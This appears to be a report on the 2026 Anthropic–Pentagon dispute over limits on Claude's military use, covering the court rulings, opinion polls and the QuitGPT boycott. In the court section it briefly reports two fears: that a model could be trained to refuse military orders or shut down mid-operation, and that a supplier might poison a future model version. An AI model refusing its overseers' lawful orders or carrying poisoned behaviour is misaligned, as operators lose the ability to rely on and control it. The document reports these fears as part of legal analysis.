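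### Whether a supplier can refuse a lawful use

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but threatened that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to serve national defence, and compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

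The Pentagon still had a serious argument. Voters elect the president and Congress, who decide what the military may do, and nobody elected Amodei. If the law on surveillance is out of date, Congress can change it. A supplier that writes its own rules into a contract takes over part of elected officials' job. Those rules may reflect the opinions of a few executives, and the next supplier might hold the opposite opinions.

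Limits also pose a practical problem, because any limit has unclear cases that someone has to interpret. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. An officer under attack can't wait for the company to answer. Contractors also build Claude into their own products, so Anthropic's rules might apply to a system the Pentagon had bought from another company.

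Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful uses of a product that missions depend on. Khlaaf, a critic of the Pentagon's AI plans, also found it worrying that private companies set the guardrails for a state's use of force.

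Amodei agreed with much of this. In his 26 February statement refusing the Pentagon's terms, he wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. It was declining to sell its product for two purposes, and he had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Hegseth had told him there were plenty of others. Michael later cited an unnamed Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei had already assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

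The democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy its AI elsewhere, but it doesn't explain why anyone else should have to. Yet on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, including those with no part in national security. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

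Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns about the designation. Other technology companies could see the risk of refusing, and trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

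### Why two courts reached opposite results

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, and that challenge went before Lin in San Francisco. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from a 2018 law on the security of federal purchases. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that this law sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

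Lin blocked the measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it. She concluded that this language covers hidden attacks, such as malicious code. Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly which restrictions it wanted and then made them public. In her view, openly refusing to give way in a contract dispute doesn't make a supplier an adversary.

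The evidence of danger was thin. It consisted of a four-page memo that Michael completed one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The government later dropped that claim, because the company has no access to models once it has delivered them, and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. But the Pentagon tests every new version before using it, and the government accepted that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

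The Pentagon had also skipped steps that Congress and its own regulations required. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures, and Lin found no sign that he had done so. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

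Lin thought this pointed to punishment. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and praised its work. Concerns about its trustworthiness appeared only after the dispute became public, and Michael complained in his memo about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order that contractors stop dealing with Anthropic.

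The D.C. Circuit had already been less sympathetic to Anthropic. In April, when the company asked it to suspend the other designation, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in a war. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

Much of the disagreement comes down to a few words. Section 4713 refers to "any person" where § 3252 refers to "an adversary", and it ends its list of threats with "otherwise manipulate" in place of "otherwise subvert". Anthropic argued that Congress still had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, disagreed. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), he read "manipulate" as meaning to skilfully arrange, operate or control something, and "deny" as meaning to decline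 to allow it. Neither requires bad intentions. The test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". (CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.)

The majority also took the danger more seriously than Lin had. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Although Anthropic can't switch Claude off remotely, it decides how to train each version, and that training could make a model refuse an order. That worry is more plausible than the one in Michael's memo, but it applies to every company that trains its models to refuse things, which includes all of the Pentagon's main suppliers. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

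Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing from the wording and history of the 2018 law that Congress wanted to stop "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable. That reading would let Hegseth use a law against saboteurs in any argument over licensing terms.

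Henderson's warning could apply to OpenAI more than to Anthropic. OpenAI advertises that it controls its own safety software and can check how the Pentagon uses its models, whereas Anthropic could do neither. The Pentagon accepts OpenAI's conditions for now, but if that changed, the stronger enforcement OpenAI advertises would seem to make it a greater "supply-chain risk" under the majority's definition. Companies that want to avoid that label therefore have a reason to choose limits they can't enforce.

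Henderson has the better argument on the statute, because the other threats it lists are things like sabotage and malicious functions, and ordinary contract terms look out of place among them. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticised the majority for leaning on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. But judges tend to defer to the military on national security, especially in wartime. Outside support didn't help Anthropic much. The opinion, on file at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, lists fifteen briefs from Anthropic's supporters, including retired military leaders, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. Thayer filed the only brief for the Pentagon.

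On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear it. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample. The government has also appealed against Lin's preliminary injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

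In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, while Lin's order protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its ordinary dealings with defence contractors. Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier and to end its contracts lawfully. If Anthropic won every remaining appeal, it would regain the right to compete for military work, but the two limits would return only if the Pentagon agreed to them or Congress imposed them.

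## What polls and survey experiments show

Only Congress can bring back Anthropic's two limits as law, so it matters whether voters want that. Polls in early 2026 found that most Americans wanted people to control lethal weapons and disliked mass surveillance at home. More Americans also sided with AI companies than with the Pentagon. But pollsters seldom asked whether the law should ban anything, and the answers varied a lot with the wording.

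### Six polls from February and March 2026

The earliest poll appears in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. The polling firm Morning Consult interviewed 1,976 adults for ITIF on 25 February, the day after Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline.

Some of the later sponsors had taken a side. Morning Consult also conducted the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president, Brad Carson, is the former Army official who doubted OpenAI's assurances about the NSA. Rocco (2026) noted in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* that Carson and a colleague had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the blacklisting. Data for Progress (2026) polled likely voters for Demand Progress,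 a campaign group that opposes warrantless surveillance and announced the results in *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026).

The other three polls are Economist/YouGov (2026), Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Date | Sponsor or pollster | Sample | Question | Result |
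|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | ITIF | 1,976 adults | Do technology companies "have a responsibility to set limits" on the use of their products, even if the government wants other uses? | 67% yes |
| 25 February | ITIF | 1,976 adults | Should AI companies "be allowed to restrict how their technology is used", or have to give the military full access? | 53% restrict, 29% full access |
| 6–8 March | Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2,200 adults | What should the government do if an AI company won't allow "domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons"? | 41% negotiate, 12% require the company to allow them, 16% ban the company from doing business in the US, 31% not sure |
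| 6–8 March | Demand Progress | 1,251 likely voters | Should the government "be able to compel AI companies to provide unrestricted access" for military operations? | 39% agree, 53% disagree |
| 6–9 March | Economist/YouGov | 1,563 adult citizens | Should the military be able to use AI tools "any way it wants", or should companies be able to restrict it? | 25% military, 44% companies, 32% not sure |
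| 8–12 March | Change Research | 1,541 registered voters | What should happen if a company doesn't want the military to use its AI "for certain purposes"? | 42% company decides, 23% compromise, 17% military decides |
| 8–12 March | Change Research | 1,541 registered voters | Which side do you align with? (after a description of the dispute) | 47% Anthropic, 31% Hegseth, 21% not sure |
| 19–23 March | Quinnipiac University | 1,397 adults | "Do you support or oppose the military using AI to select military targets?" | 36% support, 51% oppose |
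| 19–23 March | Quinnipiac University | 1,397 adults | The same, for "surveillance for security purposes" | 45% support, 44% oppose |

In every survey that asked people to choose between the companies and the military, more people chose the companies. The companies' share ranged from 42% to 53%, and the military's from 17% to 39%. Differences between the questions probably explain most of this variation.

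### How 67% became 53%

In the ITIF poll, two-thirds of respondents said technology companies have a responsibility to set limits. In the same interviews, support fell to 53% when the question named domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons and offered full military access, "to ensure national security", as the alternative.

Chance can't account for a drop of 14 points. With 1,976 people, the standard error of a percentage near 50 is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,976), or about 1.1 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, about 2.2 points. The margin on the difference between two answers from the same people depends on how many of them switched in each direction, but here it can't be more than about 4 points. (These formulas assume a random sample. Morning Consult interviewed people online and weighted their answers, so the real error is probably somewhat larger.)

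It's harder to say which change in the wording mattered. People tend to agree with a reasonable statement when nobody offers them another one, so some of the 67% may have agreed out of politeness. "Responsibility" is also a softer word than "allowed", and a person can think a company should behave well without thinking it should overrule the Pentagon. To isolate the effect of the military trade-off, Morning Consult would have had to split the sample randomly and ask both halves the same question, including the clause on national security for only one half.

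| Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies have a responsibility to set limits | 67% | 73% | 65% |
| AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses | 53% | 58% | 43% |
| Penalising Anthropic is overreach (people aware of the dispute) | 50% | 57% | 39% |
| Oppose emergency laws to compel AI companies | 45% | 57% | 29% |
| Support emergency laws to compel AI companies | 35% | 28% | 54% |

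When the question became more specific, support for limits fell by 15 points among Democrats and 22 among Republicans, although ITIF's press release described Democratic support as "largely steady." Support in the whole sample fell by only 14 points, so it must have fallen less among people who belong to neither party.

The press release also reported that 50% of "Americans" considered penalising Anthropic government overreach, while 35% thought it necessary for national security. Those figures cover only people who were aware of the dispute. Among all respondents, the split was 47% to 29%. People who knew of the dispute were more likely to have an opinion, but Anthropic's lead among them was smaller (15 points, compared with 18 among all respondents). The difference is small, but it is evidence against the idea that learning about the dispute turned people against the Pentagon.

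Most respondents, 56% of the full sample, had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the story, and 12% had heard a lot. Many of the others may have got most of their information from the questionnaire itself. It's hard to call their answers a backlash, especially since on 25 February the government had only threatened to punish Anthropic, and OpenAI hadn't yet signed its agreement for classified networks.

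### How the choice of answers matters

ITIF found that 35% would support using emergency laws to make AI companies comply. Less than two weeks later, the same polling firm asked a question for Americans for Responsible Innovation about a company that refuses, and only 12% wanted to require it to allow the disputed uses. Events may have changed some minds, but the lower figure is more likely due to the option of negotiation, which 41% chose. When Change Research offered a compromise, 23% chose it. In a poll with only two answers, these people would appear as supporters of one side or the other.

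Americans for Responsible Innovation left out another obvious answer, that the Pentagon could buy its AI from another company. Respondents who thought Anthropic was wrong but shouldn't suffer for it could only choose "not sure", which 31% of respondents chose.

A question in the same poll, on whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide by themselves when to take a life, was badly designed because its answers ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" instead of from yes to no. Although 29% agreed, only 13% opposed a rule requiring a human operator to approve lethal force, which anyone who supports letting weapons decide by themselves should oppose. Some of the 29% probably misread the question, so the poll likely overstates support for fully autonomous killing.

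Rocco's headline, that three-quarters of Americans support limits on both surveillance and autonomous weapons, is about right for weapons, since 73% wanted a human to approve lethal force. But it overstates support for limits on surveillance. Although 76% were concerned about the surveillance AI would make possible, 57% supported limits on the government's use of AI surveillance tools when asked directly, and about a quarter opposed them. Demand Progress's headline that voters "strongly oppose" the administration's plans also overstates the results. Only 32% strongly disagreed that the government should be able to compel access for military operations, and 43% strongly disagreed when the purpose was to analyse citizens' data.

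Answers to surveillance questions are especially sensitive to whose data the question mentions. Quinnipiac asked about "surveillance for security purposes" and got an even split, with Republicans in favour by 61% to 23%. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked whether the government should be allowed to track the communications and movements of American citizens continuously, and 62% said no and 24% said yes. Both results could be accurate, because watching a foreign army is different from watching one's neighbours. The second question describes something much closer to what Anthropic refused.

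Data for Progress provides the best comparison because it asked about both of Anthropic's concerns in nearly the same words. Republicans agreed by 55% to 36% that the government should be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations, but disagreed by 52% to 40% when the purpose was analysing citizens' personal data. Democrats and independents opposed compulsion in both cases. Anthropic's limit on surveillance therefore has more support across the parties than its other limit.

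Answers also depend on who the question names. Before the blacklisting, 43% of Republicans told ITIF that AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses. In early March, YouGov reported that 24% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats backed the companies' right to restrict the military. Change Research then named both sides in its description of the dispute, and 14% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats sided with Anthropic. The polls used different samples and questions, so the trend is only suggestive, but people seem to have divided by party as the dispute became a fight with the Trump administration. Hegseth was unpopular (29% favourable and 43% unfavourable in the Economist/YouGov poll), and some of the 47% who backed Anthropic may have been reacting against him.

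Several Trump voters who commented in the Change Research survey also gave a reason that has little to do with AI. They thought a company that takes government money gives up its say over how the government uses the product. One compared Anthropic to a fork manufacturer that forbids right-handed use.

### When a rival builds the weapon first

Americans' opposition to developing autonomous weapons weakens when they imagine that other countries already have them. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 poll that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit focused on technology and national security. Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons by 48% to 39%. When asked to suppose that other nations had developed them first, they supported American development by 53% to 32%.

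Gallup polled 3,128 adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*. The share who *strongly* supported developing AI weapons roughly doubled, to 25%, when respondents considered other nations developing them. Axios' headline names China, but Gallup's summary refers to "other nations". A question that named China might have produced a bigger shift, or a smaller one among people tired of hearing about it.

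The effect was already present in 2018, when a Brookings survey of adult internet users found that 30% wanted AI developed for warfare and 39% didn't. If adversaries were already developing it, 45% were in favour and 25% against, a swing of 29 points in net support. Gallup found a swing of 30 points seven years later, even though AI had changed enormously in between.

Neither survey was a true experiment, because pollsters asked the same people about weapons with and without a rival, and respondents could easily see what the extra condition was for. The political scientist Michael Horowitz addressed this problem in research he published in 2016. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2015 American experiment of this kind in which researchers varied how they presented the weapons. Support was 61% when the weapons protected US soldiers and worked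 better than the alternatives, and 41% when they were offensive and no more effective.

Because that comparison changed two things at once, it doesn't show whether protection or effectiveness did more to raise support. It did show that a percentage for or against autonomous weapons is nearly meaningless without a scenario. Research by Horowitz and Maxey in 2026 helps explain why. It found that some opponents have a moral objection to removing humans from life-and-death decisions, while others object only if they expect the weapons to work badly. Better technology might win over the second group but not the first.

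Attitudes outside the United States can be quite different. In a 2024 survey in Japan by Arai and Matsumoto, also covered in the review, respondents cared more about protecting civilians than soldiers but had no significant preference for remote-controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones. In a 2015 international survey by the Open Roboethics Institute, 71% of respondents preferred that their own country use remote-controlled weapons.

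The rival-nation effect has limits that matter for the Anthropic dispute. Data for Progress introduced its military question with the Pentagon's argument that it needs unrestricted access to keep its advantage over "countries like China and Russia", but voters still opposed compelling a company to grant that access, by 53% to 39%. The introduction also mentioned weapons that kill without human approval, which would have increased opposition. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was riskier, light regulation of AI companies or strict regulation that might let countries like China take the lead. Light regulation worried more of them, by 43% to 33%. Neither pollster asked a version that left out the rival countries, so the size of the effect is unknown. But it seems that people can support building an American weapon because China has one without accepting that as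 a reason to override an AI company or leave it unregulated.

A campaign to ban autonomous weapons in only one country would be very vulnerable to this effect, because opponents could trigger it just by mentioning China. Nobody knows whether the war with Iran has changed the balance. Gallup interviewed another 3,152 adults for the same project in June 2026, but the published summary of Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) focuses on trust, training and jobs.

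### Nine countries and six uses of military AI

Most polls ask about killer robots or about "AI tools" in general, but most of the Pentagon's uses fall between the two. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) covers six specific uses. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries (China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) in January 2026, before the Anthropic dispute became public. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterwards.

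All respondents rated how appropriate each use was, from 1 to 7. The uses varied in whether they involved lethal force and how much the machine did on its own.

| | AI supports a decision | A human remains in the loop | AI acts by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not lethal | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommends safe evacuation routes during combat | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications |
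| Lethal | Identifies possible targets for air strikes | Suggests ways to attack during combat | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

People in every country rated the non-lethal uses higher on average, and the fully autonomous lethal system came last everywhere, but its average fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, and only 4 is consistent with that result.) The average American respondent was therefore at least neutral about a machine that kills without human intervention, a month before 79% of respondents to ITIF's survey said that a human should *always* make the final decision to use lethal force.

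The wording seems to be the best explanation for the difference between these two results. Jungherr and colleagues described a *defence* system that destroys "enemy units" and didn't mention people or mistakes, while ITIF's statement was about lethal force in general. Someone could agree with that statement in principle and still make an exception for a machine guarding a base. A legislator drafting a ban would have to decide whether to allow that exception, and the 79% figure doesn't help with that decision.

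Of the attitudes the researchers tested, the belief that AI benefits society was the strongest predictor of support for military AI. People who scored one point higher on that belief rated the military uses 0.45 points higher on average, with their other answers held constant. Hawkish views on the use of force came next, at 0.17. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no relationship with support across the six uses combined (−0.01). It did predict lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system, but belief in AI's benefits was still about four times as strong a predictor.

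In the YouGov data, 45% of Americans who expected AI to have mostly good effects on society thought the military should be able to use AI any way it wants, compared with 18% of those who expected mostly bad effects.

*Beyond Killer Robots* is a one-time survey without random assignment, so it can't establish that this relationship is causal. People may like AI because they admire what armies do with it, or some third attitude may explain both. If liking AI does increase support for its military use, anger about chatbots and lost jobs could do more to reduce that support than the arguments of disarmament campaigners.

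These results call for some caution, because people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that respondents may think their country can't do without a dangerous technology, or that high-risk answers come from people who think AI is important. Another possibility is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question. That would make the perceived benefits and risks of AI both appear to increase support, and it would hide some of the effect of moral opposition.

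Only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. The differences between countries were strongly related to local security fears. For example, people in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain who distrusted Russia were more favourable to military AI.

### Whether the dispute made people want AI regulated

Large majorities think AI is developing too fast, but they already thought so before the backlash began. In January 2026, 6 in 10 voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% between 17 and 23 February, just before Hegseth's ultimatum.

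Later polls found similar results. YouGov (2026) recorded 71% in early May, and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) recorded 64% in October. The questions differ slightly, so they could mask a small change. Still, after a blacklisting, a war and months of litigation, the October result was one point above Pew's.

At the end of May, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Also, if the Pentagon dispute had caused this worry, the parties should have been much further apart, as they were over Anthropic itself.

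In March 74% told Quinnipiac that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025, an increase only a little larger than sampling error. Over the same period the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, which is a more obvious reason to want regulation than the dispute. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* also reported growing pessimism about jobs and less trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. The dispute might have contributed to the loss of trust, but businesses have given people plenty of other reasons for it.

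Fears about human survival have also become prominent. In September, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, as Our World in Data reported in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). People with this worry might support a ban on superintelligence without having any opinion on Pentagon contracts.

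The most suggestive evidence comes from Napolitan News Service polls. In July 2025, 48% of voters thought programs like ChatGPT were good for America and 28% thought they were bad. By 9–10 March 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI signed its classified agreement, they were evenly split, at 39% each. But the two polls were eight months apart, and the public had also been almost evenly divided in June 2023 (35% to 34%), so the summer of 2025 may have been the exception.

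Some commentators have connected the dispute to public distrust more directly than the evidence supports. The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* cited a finding that 60% of Americans distrust AI, but Gallup collected that data in 2025, before the dispute. That distrust may have affected how people saw the dispute, but it can't have resulted from it.

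Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* includes open-ended answers collected in May. A 62-year-old Democrat in Ohio said Anthropic's refusal had made her "more positive about them than any of the others", and Slingshot found similar praise from people of both parties. These comments show that the dispute changed some people's opinion of the company, but not how many people changed their minds or whether any of them now wanted a law.

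Interviewing the same people before and after an event is a better way to measure change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,241 Americans about AI between 17 February and 20 March, and again in June or July. However, some people gave their "before" answers after the blacklisting and the start of the war. Those two events came a day apart, so their effects would be hard to separate even with a perfectly timed panel.

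### Siding with a company, wanting limits and wanting a ban

The easiest way to misuse the polls is to treat support for Anthropic as support for a ban. A voter might side with Anthropic because she thinks companies should be free to refuse business, and oppose a ban for the same reason. Another might want a strict law on autonomous weapons because he thinks unelected executives shouldn't set the rules. One independent told Change Research that Congress should decide when and how the government can use companies' AI. Similar calls were common among respondents who rejected all three answers the poll offered.

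Support for limits is wider and less partisan than support for Anthropic, at least when the limit is human control of lethal force. In the ITIF poll, 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans wanted a human to make the final decision. The parties disagreed about using AI to select targets, which Republicans supported by 56% to 27% and Democrats opposed by 72% to 20% in a Quinnipiac poll. Opposition also differed by age, at 69% among Generation Z and 32% among people born before 1946. Maven already has AI choose targets and a human approve strikes, so a Republican who wants both has no reason to ask for a new law.

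General questions about regulation are even less informative. In Verasight's *March 2026 Variety Survey* (2026), 90% wanted "significant or some" government regulation of AI, but that includes people who would be satisfied with very little. Quinnipiac's 74% is more useful because it counts people who wanted the government to do *more*, though they could have been thinking of deepfakes, data centres or their jobs.

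There is little direct evidence on bans. ITIF found that 34% of Republicans thought AI-controlled weapons should be banned as too dangerous and unethical, while 48% thought the United States must develop them to stay ahead. But 79% agreed that the country should research and develop these weapons, even if it chose not to deploy them. Since 34% and 79% add up to 113%, at least 13% of Republicans must have supported both a ban and development. They presumably took "banned" to mean something like "not used".

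Among all adults, 49% wanted to research AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, 21% wanted to develop and deploy them, and 13% opposed any research. The 49% and the 13% together make 62% against deployment, which is solid support for a ban on use as long as respondents are not told that a rival has the weapons. Only the 13% come close to supporting a ban on development.

Quinnipiac's survey did offer a ban as an option, but for AI-generated images and audio in political advertising, not military AI. Of those surveyed, 38% wanted the federal government to ban them all and 45% preferred to require disclosure. If the only choices had been a ban or nothing, some of the 45% would surely have chosen the ban. Polls on military AI need a similar middle option before anyone can tell how many people would insist on a ban.

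Of the six polls, only the Data for Progress survey included a question about a specific law. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which permits some surveillance without a warrant, was due for renewal in April 2026. Among likely voters, 12% wanted Congress to renew it unchanged, 37% would renew it only with restrictions on buying personal data, and 37% wouldn't renew it at all. The restrictions would effectively ban buying such data without a court order, and renewal with them was the most popular choice among Republicans (41%). They would also address part of Anthropic's concern. But the question didn't mention AI, and Anthropic probably had little effect on the answers.

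### How much people care

Legislators pay attention to opinions that could lose them an election. By that standard, military AI was a minor issue in early 2026. Respondents to the Economist/YouGov poll chose their most important issue from a list of fifteen that didn't include AI. Inflation came first with 23%, while national security got 6% and civil liberties 5%. Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues in January, although AI had grown in importance more than any other issue over the previous year.

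Strong answers to a pollster are a poor guide to what people will do. In the Americans for Responsible Innovation poll, 55% strongly agreed that lethal decisions need human judgment, a level few political questions reach. But agreeing takes no effort, and in the same week only 15% told Napolitan News Service that they were very closely following news about the government's use of AI. None of the six pollsters published figures on whether people would vote against a candidate, give money to a campaign or give up a product over military AI.

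Even when public interest is low, a measure that most voters vaguely like and few oppose can pass if an organised group pushes for it, which fits Kolcava's conclusion about where pressure for regulation comes from. It can also fail if the Pentagon and its suppliers push back, because few voters will notice. Those who do notice may not know whom to blame or believe. When ITIF asked respondents whom they trusted most on decisions about AI, 25% were not sure, 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board, 14% chose the military and 14% chose AI companies.

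## What users and employees did

In the week OpenAI signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at several times the usual rate, and hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter defending Anthropic's two limits. OpenAI amended the agreement three days after signing it. The protest appears to have succeeded, though some of the most quoted numbers don't measure what they seem to.

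### The QuitGPT campaign

QuitGPT, the best-known boycott, began before the Pentagon dispute and was originally about political donations. In the interview *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers told Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information, that the boycott began over a gift from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife to MAGA Inc., a group that raises money for Trump. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) put the donation at $25 million. In early February, QuitGPT promised on its website to end the boycott once OpenAI's executives stopped giving money to Trump, Republicans and their super PAC.

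The Daily Star's *OpenAI faces backlash over Pentagon deal; QuitGPT movement arises* quoted the campaign's new slogan after the Pentagon agreement: "ChatGPT takes Trump's killer robot deal. It's time to quit." The organisers kept their demand about donations and also demanded that OpenAI refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. Both demands are directed at OpenAI. The organisers also talk about pressuring regulators, but they didn't make a new law a condition for ending the boycott.

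QuitGPT organizers held a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco but gave no attendance figure. One supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth over a million dollars a year. High school students in Minnesota started setting up clubs, and a group at Berkeley planned a QuitGPT rave.

QuitGPT's own count of its supporters grew quickly. Futurism reported 700,000 in mid-February, when the campaign defined taking action as sharing the boycott on social media or joining on its website. Farrant (2026) reported 1.5 million on 2 March, and FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reported 2.5 million soon afterwards. The count had reached four million by June, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

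| Date | Claimed total | What counted as taking action | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | 700,000 | Sharing on social media or joining on the website | Futurism, QuitGPT |
| 2 March | 1.5 million | Cancelling, sharing or signing up | Farrant |
| Early March | 2.5 million | Cancelling, pledging to stop or sharing | FOX 13 News |
| June | 4 million | An estimate from website signatures, share counts and app usage data | Tom's Guide |
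| Undated interview | 4.5 million | Joining through social media or the petition | *Raving Against the Machine* |

Nearly half of the 1.5 million had therefore joined before Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. TechRounder's *QuitGPT Is Turning OpenAI Into A Trust Referendum and ChatGPT Cancellation* traced the claim that 2.5 million people had stopped using ChatGPT to the campaign's website, where the figure referred only to people who had "taken action". A share count could also include the same person several times.

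Some supporters misread the number too. Common Dreams reported that QuitGPT had got 1.5 million people to cancel or stop using ChatGPT, and that the group had gone online after the Pentagon deal. Psst.org's introduction to its interview with the organisers credited the campaign with over four million cancelled subscriptions, but the organisers estimated in the interview that they had caused just over 200,000.

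Even 200,000 cancellations may be too high, since Psst.org didn't verify the figure. OpenAI had about 50 million consumer subscribers in February, so it would have lost 0.4% of them to the campaign. PitchBook (2026) put OpenAI's churn, the share of subscribers who leave within a year, at 41%. At that rate, about 20.5 million subscribers would leave each year, or 56,000 a day, and QuitGPT's cancellations would equal less than four days of ordinary ones.

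The organisers also claimed that the cancellations cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI had no public share price in March, so they could not have measured the drop that way. They may have calculated it from lost revenue. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscriptions bring in $48 million a year. Published estimates from Sacra, a research firm, value OpenAI at about 31 times its annual revenue, and 31 times $48 million is about $1.5 billion.

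### What a 295% rise in uninstalls means

The app analytics firm Sensor Tower has better data because it didn't rely on self-reported participation. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before.

A 295% rise means that uninstalls reached 3.95 times their earlier number. Lee didn't give that number, but if 1 in 1,000 users deletes the app on a normal day, about 4 in 1,000 would have deleted it that Saturday.

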